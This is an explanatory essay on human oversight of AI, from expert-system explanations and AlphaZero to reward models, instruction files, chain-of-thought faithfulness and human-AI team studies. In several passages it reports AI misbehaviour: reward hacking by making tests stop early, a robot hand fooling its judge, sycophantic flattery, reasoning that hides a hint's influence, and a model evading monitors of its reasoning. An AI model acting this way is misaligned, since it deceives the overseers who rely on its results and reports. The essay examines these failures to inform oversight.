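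Microsoft Office 97, released in January 1997, included the Office Assistant, an animated character best known as a paper clip nicknamed Clippy. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), the Office group adapted code from Microsoft Bob, an earlier product that had failed, and Horvitz's prototype was part of their motivation. The Assistant used Lumière's methods to interpret users' requests for help, but a fairly simple set of rules determined when it interrupted them with tips. The Office team left out the prototype's estimate of whether help was welcome, its slider and its windows that closed by themselves. Horvitz writes that he and his colleagues had worried the tips would distract people.

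Many users found the Assistant irritating. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007. Horvitz's explanation is plausible, but the product he was describing had left out part of his own design, and customers never got to compare it with the full version. Even experts watching the screen were usually uncertain, so the full version might have stayed silent most of the time.

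### Teaching by painting

LookOut learned in the background while its user dealt with email. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, at Brigham Young University, made teaching the software the user's main activity. In 2003 they described interactive machine learning as a quick cycle in which a user gives examples, sees the result and corrects it.

Their program, Crayons, was for designers who wanted to use a camera to control a computer but knew little about image processing. To make a program that could find a hand, for instance, the designer took an image and painted part of the hand one colour and part of the background another. Crayons trained a decision tree on the painted pixels, then coloured the rest of the image to show how the tree classified it. If the tree classified part of a desk as skin, the designer painted that part as background and retrained the tree.

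In conventional machine learning, a specialist chose the features and collected the labelled examples before training, which could take a long time. Fails and Olsen needed a method that trained in seconds and selected useful features from a large set by itself. They thought the first result could be rough, since the user would correct it.

Crayons suited this approach because people can see at a glance where a hand is and which pixels the classifier has mislabeled. Few errors in medical or financial advice are as easy to see. Even with images, the designer corrected only the mistakes she saw in her own pictures, so a classifier that looked perfect on them could still fail in different lighting or on another person's hand.

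### Did seeing the reasons help?

Crayons showed users its mistakes but not the reasons for them. Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and colleagues wanted users to see a program's reasons and change them, an approach they called explanatory debugging. Their 2015 prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. For each message, it displayed the words that had affected its prediction, with bars showing how important each word was. If an irrelevant word led the program to put hockey messages in the baseball folder, the user could remove the word or change the height of its bar, and the program would update its predictions.

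Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people one of two versions of a program that sorted messages into folders. EluciDebug explained its reasons and let people change them directly. The other version gave no explanations, and people could correct it only by putting messages in the right folder. The people with EluciDebug scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the program worked, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly. Seeing the reasons probably helped, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from that and how much from being able to change them. The task also suited this approach, because most people can tell whether a message is about hockey, and the program used a simple method based on word counts, so its explanations could describe the actual calculation.

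Other studies of direct correction have been less encouraging. In 2007 Jae-wook Ahn and colleagues let people edit the keywords that a news program used to represent their interests, and the program's recommendations got worse. In 2019 Tongshuang Wu, Daniel Weld and Jeffrey Heer studied people who chose which words a program should use to tell positive from negative opinions. On average, these choices did not improve the program, and they could make it less accurate on new text. People were correcting the errors they could see without knowing what else each change would affect. Davis's TEIRESIAS carried the same risk, and MYCIN's builders dealt with it by rerunning old cases. A tool for ordinary users would need to do this checking for them.

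Explanations and requests for feedback can also change what people expect. In two experiments published in 2020, Alison Smith-Renner and colleagues varied whether people saw a model's reasons and whether they could respond. People who saw a poor model's reasons but could not respond were frustrated. People also expected the model to correct itself, whether or not they had given feedback. This could weaken oversight, since someone who expects this has less reason to report mistakes. The same year, Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan found that people who gave feedback to an image-recognition system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when their feedback had improved it.

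### The 2019 guidelines

By 2019, advice for designers of AI products was plentiful but scattered. That year, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft, including Horvitz, condensed it into 18 guidelines. They merged 168 recommendations from industry, research papers and public articles into 20, then reduced the list to 18 after checking it against existing products. Next, they asked 49 design practitioners to look for cases where 20 familiar products followed or broke the guidelines. They rewrote the guidelines that the practitioners found confusing, and experts reviewed the new wording.

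Several guidelines resemble Horvitz's principles of 1999. For example, users should be able to call up, dismiss and correct the system easily, and it should offer help at a suitable time. Others deal with systems that change over months. Such a system should learn from the user's behaviour but adapt cautiously, notify users when its abilities change, and show them how their actions will affect what it does. The person who marked an email as unimportant would then know whether she had dismissed one message or taught the program to hide others like it.

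The tests showed that practitioners could understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but not that people work better with products that follow them. Tianyi Li, Amershi and colleagues later had people judge descriptions of products that followed or broke a guideline. This measured people's opinions of the products but not whether they noticed the products' errors.

### Systems that keep changing

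Qian Yang, Aaron Steinfeld and colleagues asked in 2020 why AI was still so difficult to design for. Drawing on earlier research and their own projects and teaching, they identified two causes. Designers often do not know what a system will be able to do, especially if it keeps learning after release. Its outputs may also be too varied to plan for, unlike those of a camera feature that marks faces, where a designer can prepare for a missed face and a false alarm. They divided systems into four levels of difficulty, the highest being systems that keep learning and produce open-ended outputs.

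Interface designers usually sketch a product, test a cheap prototype on a few people and fix the problems before anyone builds the real thing. This works badly at the top level, where systems keep changing and can produce many different outputs. A designer cannot sketch every output, and a hidden person who plays the part of the program, as Lumière's experts did, will make human mistakes rather than those of a learned system. If the designer waits for the working system, changes are expensive, and this month's test results may not apply next month. Yang and colleagues thought ordinary methods could still work for systems with fixed abilities and few possible outputs.

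After a search that found about 890 papers, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) drew a similar contrast in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*. Designers of conventional software could assume it would behave as designed and concentrate on whether people could use it, while AI systems may behave in ways their designers did not expect. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the 737's flight computer followed fixed rules and still surprised its pilots.

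Chatbots based on language models have since made open-ended output common and changed how people correct programs. A chatbot can often apply a correction for the rest of a conversation without retraining, but unless the product stores the correction, the user may have to repeat it in the next conversation. In 2024 Justin Weisz and colleagues at IBM published six design principles for programs that generate text, images and other material. One principle concerns variability, because the same request can produce different results each time. A user who gets a good answer after correcting such a program therefore needs to try the request several more times to tell whether the correction worked.

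## How machines came to learn without human-written rules

A chatbot runs on a neural network, the kind of program that Caruana's team decided in the 1990s was too risky to use on pneumonia patients. Such networks have since replaced hand-written rules in much of AI. People still contribute a great deal to them, but mostly through examples, goals and judgements about results.

### What a neural network stores

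A neural network is a large calculation made of small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. The first layer of units works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and every later layer works on the outputs of the layer before.

Training changes the weights. Suppose a single unit receives the inputs 1 and 0.5, and its weights are 0.8 and −0.6. Its output is

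0.8 × 1 + (−0.6) × 0.5 = 0.5

If the right answer is 1, the output is too low by 0.5. The training program multiplies this error by each weight's input and adds a small fraction of the result, say a tenth, to that weight. The weights become 0.85 and −0.575, and the output rises to 0.5625. The next example may push the weights partly back. In a network with many layers, a method called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, so the program can adjust all the weights together. After millions of such steps, the weights contain whatever the network has learned.

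Each weight in Samuel's checkers formula applied to a feature he had defined. Strong chess programs still worked this way in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a champion program, scored a position by adding up weighted features such as king safety, trapped pieces and possession of both bishops. A grandmaster could object that the weight for the two bishops was too high.

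A weight inside a neural network connects two units that nobody has named. Its effect depends on all the other weights leading into and out of those units. Each judgement draws on many units, which usually contribute to many other judgements too. Anyone with access to the network can read a weight's value, but that value is not a statement an expert could approve or reject.

### From human games to self-play

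DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, chose the board game Go, where handcrafted features had worked badly. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, and programs had to learn instead.

The original AlphaGo started from human play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the system in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. Another network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the first network's predictions to choose which moves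 to explore and the estimates to judge the resulting positions. The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the one trained by self-play, even though the latter was the stronger player, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its single network started with random weights, so it played random moves at first. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone. After the game, training adjusted the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. For example, if the network had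 rated a position 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the player to move went on to win, the error was 0.8. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which produced better games to learn from. Samuel's program had also used look-ahead search to correct its evaluations of positions.

AlphaZero used almost the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game. The AlphaZero results below come from Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *AlphaZero* (2018).

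| Program | What people supplied besides the rules | Match results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Human games and some handcrafted features | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Much the same | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Human games to start with, and handcrafted features | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
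| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | The layout and symmetries of the board | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 after three days' training; a larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | The layout of each board | Against Stockfish, 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses; won 91.2% of games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

An earlier match against Stockfish had been less convincing. ChessBase's *The future is here* reports that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, but critics objected that a fixed minute per move and a small memory had handicapped Stockfish. In the 2018 match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

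AlphaGo Zero's builders also trained an identical network on human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues warned that expert data may limit what a system can achieve, citing *Building Expert Systems*, which Lenat helped edit before he started Cyc.

"Without human knowledge" needs some qualification. People wrote the rules and the scoring into the program, arranged the network to match the board's grid, and borrowed its design from image recognition. AlphaZero also used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games. Above all, a board game can be simulated perfectly and always has a clear result, so the program could play millions of games and learn from the result of each one. Hospitals cannot test prescriptions this way because they cannot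 treat the same patient a million times.

### Getting the knowledge back out

Experts have trouble judging a program that has surpassed them. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, and Lee said it had changed his mind about whether a machine could be creative. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, some of its strange moves were bad.

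Self-play can also leave gaps that no human teacher would have left. AlphaGo Zero learned very late about ladders, long sequences of captures that beginners learn early. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported a more serious weakness in KataGo, a later program that had also learned mainly by self-play. They trained an opponent to look for KataGo's mistakes, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It sometimes lured KataGo into misjudging a ring of stones, a tactic that a good amateur could learn to use without a computer. MYCIN's builders could have added a missing rule, but KataGo's developers had to give it more examples and hope that training closed the gap. In later tests, newly trained opponents could still exploit the retrained versions.

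Some of what such programs learn is familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in the activity of the program's network, although none had been there when training began. Their method starts from concepts people already have, so it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players did not have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a pattern present when AlphaZero preferred one line of play and weaker or absent when it rejected another. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from a few examples and that appeared more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The concepts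 had no names, so the team taught each one using positions in which it was prominent.

Four leading grandmasters first solved a set of these puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's answers to others, and finally solved a new set.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but judging by the percentages, each had only 12 or 16 puzzles per set, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Nobody took both tests without the lesson, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice or from easier puzzles. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is stronger than any person, but a radiologist who learned to agree with a diagnostic program might also learn its errors. The method could also miss knowledge that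 the network does not store as a single direction. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) have since published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

The study reverses knowledge engineering because people are trying to get knowledge out of a machine that cannot produce explanations. The study gives some evidence that a learned system can meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires that people perform better by using what the machine has learned. The grandmasters could learn from examples because they already knew almost everything else about chess.

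### The bitter lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from decades of such results that building researchers' own knowledge into a program helps at first and is satisfying to them, but eventually becomes an obstacle. As the cost of computing falls, general methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning, end up doing much better. Sutton wanted programs that could "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

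Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" describes four fields in which general methods that relied on computation outperformed methods built on human knowledge. In chess, a program using deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who wanted programs to play as people do. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later displaced much of what was left. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

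Sutton's chess example is less clear-cut than he makes it. Deep Blue, the 1997 winner, combined massive search with human knowledge, using handcrafted features to evaluate positions. *Learning to Play* says the conventional approach has worked well for chess and shogi, and credits AlphaZero with showing that one general method could be strong too. But later developments support Sutton. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020 and dropped its handcrafted evaluation in 2024.

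The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the image-recognition networks Sutton admired worked because people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. The networks lacked other useful knowledge. One mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error that no person who knows stop signs are red would make. Training on more labelled pictures might fix this, but people would then have to collect and label them. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge, because people have only moved their effort into the network's design, the data and the training. He also objected to the amount of money and energy that so much computing uses.

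Katherine Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) took up the same dispute. *A Turing Award for deep learning*, a later newsletter from Dynamically Typed, adds that researchers also choose the measure of success. A good score in speech recognition is nearly the same thing as the real goal, but when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence", a program can keep improving its score without getting closer to it.

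Both sides have since found support. Companies kept buying more computing, and general methods kept improving, often with less built into them. AlphaZero, for instance, did not use the symmetries of the Go board that AlphaGo Zero had used, and still beat it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) republished Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*. He thought its claim kept proving right but asked where its limits lay. In an interview the same month, Sutton questioned whether language models were an example of his lesson, because they depend so heavily on human-written text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

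Sutton is probably right that written knowledge limits performance in many fields, and Brooks is right that people continue to shape the result. Their dispute matters for oversight because it shows that human choices have moved from written rules to the training data and the score a system is trained to raise. A doctor could read a MYCIN rule during a consultation, but the user of a learned system rarely sees the data or the score.

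### How a language model gets its knowledge

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a passage of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the error is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. If the probability rises to 0.5, the error falls to 1 bit. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

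Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge. A model completing a sentence about tetracycline and small children will do better if its weights capture the fact that the drug can stain their teeth. Nobody has to interview a doctor to supply this fact, because many doctors have already written about it. But training rewards predicting what a text is likely to say, whether or not it is true. A model trained on old medical teaching would have picked up the discredited idea that bacteria eat the glucose in spinal fluid.

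A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with another question, since lists of questions are common. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe how about 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings, another network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score. If two answers have scores of *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the one scored *a* is

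1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is about 0.73. The language model then generated answers, and training made high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

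More recent training also uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero on such tasks, with no worked solutions or human comparisons at this stage. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. R1-Zero learned much as AlphaGo Zero did, except that it started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

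### When the judge can be fooled

In these later stages, people say which results they want instead of how to produce them. Like rule induction, this avoids much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without a written definition of one, using about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips.

The method rewards whatever the judge approves, and the judge may miss something. In related work, OpenAI's researchers tried to train a simulated hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the person watching to have succeeded. Another camera would have helped in that case, but a better view is not enough for a judge who lacks the knowledge to assess an answer.

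Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on difficult reading questions and programming tasks. After training on human feedback, a language model got no better at the tasks, but people given a few minutes to check its work became more likely to accept wrong answers. The rate of such mistakes rose by about 24 per cent on the reading questions and 18 per cent on the programming tasks. The time limit probably made this worse, though people who check a machine's work on the job are often short of time too.

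Judges may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company thought one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model seemed off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI released the update anyway.

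Automatic checks have the same weakness in another form. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had found ways to make a program stop early so that the tests registered a pass. A test measures only what its author thought to check, so someone has to compare the score with the real goal, which is harder when the system has more expertise in the task than they do.

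### The return of written instructions

Developers have partly gone back to writing down what they want. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to short written principles, then learn from the rewritten versions. The model also used these principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human comparisons about harmful content. In 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, including whose instructions should prevail when a developer's and a user's conflict.

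Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is much longer than the company's early list of principles and gives reasons for much of its guidance. Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules lacked such reasons. Anthropic hopes that a model trained on reasons will cope better with cases the text does not mention. This is plausible, but the text affects behaviour only through training, so publishing a principle does not show that the model has learned it.

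Instruction files are more modest, and the user controls them. Programmers who work with AI agents often keep a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with notes such as which tests to run and which folders to leave alone. The agent's software adds this text to the model's input when a session starts. Anyone who notices a recurring mistake can add a line in plain English and see the effect in the next session, without retraining the model or needing a knowledge engineer to write the rule. Davis wanted to give MYCIN's experts much the same ability.

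A line added to a model's instruction file works differently from one of MYCIN's rules. MYCIN applied its rule against tetracycline whenever the patient's record met the rule's conditions, and it kept a record of having done so. If an instruction file forbids deleting anything in a folder called "archive", the model works out its next step from that sentence and everything else in its input, using weights that nobody can read. It will usually comply, and it may even avoid overwriting a file, which the sentence does not mention but its author would have wanted to prevent. But it may also overlook the sentence in a long session, give more weight to a later request, or decide that moving a file out of the folder is allowed. Afterwards there is no reliable record of which sentence determined what the model did, and the model's own account of its reasoning is uncertain evidence.

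Adding instructions can also make a model less likely to follow each one. In 2025 Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 language models to write a business report that included every word on a list. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68 per cent of them. Few instruction files are that long, and newer models may do better, but no MYCIN rule stopped working because there were too many others. An owner who must never lose the archive therefore needs to remove the agent's permission to delete files there, so that ordinary software blocks any attempt, whatever the model outputs.

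## How well people judge the advice of learned systems

A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool cannot block its errors with a rule set in advance, as an owner can block the deletion of her archive. Any of the tool's marks may be wrong, so the radiologist has to judge each one, knowing less about where it came from than a MYCIN user could learn by typing WHY. Developers have added explanations to help, and researchers have tested whether these make people better at rejecting bad advice.

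### Traces, approximations and self-reports

MYCIN's explanations, like a path through a small decision tree, were traces of the steps the program had taken. A neural network has no rules to display, so many explanations of one are approximations that another program works out afterwards. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published a common method, LIME, in 2016. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose a network rates a beer review containing the words "wonderful" and "flat" as 70 per cent likely to be positive. The figure falls to 25 per cent without "wonderful" and rises to 90 per cent without "flat". This formula fits all three results:

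probability = 0.45 + 0.45*w* − 0.20*f*

Here *w* is 1 if the review contains "wonderful" and 0 if not, and *f* works the same way for "flat". The program can then highlight "wonderful" as the word that counted most. But the formula also implies a probability of 45 per cent for the review without either word, and the network might give a very different figure. The formula describes the network's output for reviews similar to this one, but not how the network calculates that output.

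Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that if an approximation used to explain a model agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell when. Some explanations are even less accurate. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones. Several methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced much the same highlights, so the highlights could not have depended much on what the networks had learned.

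A language model can also write an account of its own reasoning, and many recent models write a long one, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought can affect the answer because the model predicts each word from all the text so far, including its own. But the model can also answer directly from the question, so the chain of thought may contain sensible steps that had no effect on the answer.

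### Explanations and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in several studies which had found that people decided better when an AI explained its advice. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, either with or without its help. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their score, even if they cannot tell good advice from bad.

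They therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Some worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or phrases that one of the researchers had picked out. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book.

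On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88 per cent, not a significant difference, and the phrases chosen by hand did no better. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, this raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net effect. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there.

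These participants were online workers doing short tasks that needed no training. A specialist may get more from an explanation that contains something she can check, as doctors did when they saw the rule about asthma. The highlighted words gave the participants little to check, because they marked evidence for the AI's answer, and a review with a misleading opening contains plenty of evidence for the wrong answer.

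### Deciding before seeing the advice

Perry Miller's critiquing program avoided this problem by having doctors commit to a plan before they saw any advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a similar idea on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

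Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
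| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | no advice given |

The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not remove it, and people without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On these figures, people who had to think first must have done about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, presumably because they also rejected more good advice. The designs could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

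The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is best. Participants also found the designs more complex than advice shown immediately. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, the designs helped when the advice was wrong, but mainly for people who said they enjoyed hard thinking, which an employer cannot assume of everyone appointed to check an AI.

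Feedback on whether each answer was right may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 earlier papers and found that most studies left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone when participants had this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. Bansal's participants saw the correct answer after every item and explanations still did not help them, so feedback may be necessary but not sufficient. It is also hard to provide in many jobs; a radiologist, for example, may not learn for a year or more that she missed a tumour.

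### How far to believe a model's stated reasoning

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as the path by which all the relevant information in the question reaches the answer. If researchers change the written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model probably answered directly from the question, and the reasoning only justified that answer.

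In another test, researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, the hint has probably affected it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler version, in which the right answer to every sample question was A. The models began to favour A and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

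Models trained to reason at length disclose more of what influenced their answers than older models do, but they still leave out a great deal. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning of 12 openly available models with the answers they gave users, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of cases, with rates for individual models from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent. Some models would have chosen the wrong answer without the hint, so not every case shows the hint's influence. Because the rates vary so widely, a person who has learned how far to trust one model's account of its reasoning cannot assume that another's deserves the same trust.

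Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable if it contains signs of trouble when there is trouble. An overseer mainly needs this, and may not need the reasoning to be a complete account. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out important factors. Signs of trouble are also stronger evidence than their absence. For example, reasoning that mentions a plan to cheat on a test is a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the model isn't cheating.

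Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what its reasoning contained and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to avoid detection, so it does not show that Astra hides misconduct in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the earlier model. Still, the results weaken the argument that people can rely on reading a model's reasoning to detect misconduct, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need other methods as well.

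According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that lets a model pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. Several outside experts told the magazine they mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning was completely opaque.

### When a person and an AI do better together

Most of these experiments measured whether people did better with help. Someone appointing an overseer also needs to know whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each difference between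 average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about the measured score would usually have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

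| Comparison with the better partner | Average difference |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for oversight. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, which is what an overseer does. One group of researchers used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task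 are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from this that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This doesn't follow, because the losses are measured against the AI working alone. The people judging hotel reviews did worse than the AI would have, but far better than they did without it. A better model does weaken the case for having a person make the final decision, at least where average accuracy is the only aim.

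The comparison with the better partner is also strict. Organisations don't always know in advance which partner is better, and picking the one that did best in a small experiment tends to overstate how good it is. The average loss may not be permanent either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro's team found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

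A newer synthesis suggests that the loss persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. They calculate from 420 papers that people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better partner. The results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task, though this correlation doesn't show whether the division of labour was the reason.

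The newer synthesis also found that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This is consistent with Bansal's result, because explanations that only make people accept more advice will still help them whenever the AI performs better than they do. The synthesis used an automated method, and its agents may have missed studies or copied figures wrongly. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check.

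### Two generations of breast-screening software

Radiologists have used software to look for breast cancer long enough to compare early expectations with results. The United States approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. These programs marked suspicious spots only after the radiologist had examined the image and made her own judgment, an order broadly in line with Buçinca's work. Laboratory tests had been encouraging, Medicare paid extra for using the software, and by 2008 American clinics used it for about three-quarters of screening mammograms.

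In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared results at 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly given a clear result fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study of more than 600,000 later mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Those who read some mammograms with it and some without missed more cancers when they used it. The software produced many false marks for every real cancer, so radiologists had good reason to ignore most marks, and some may have come to treat an unmarked area as safe.

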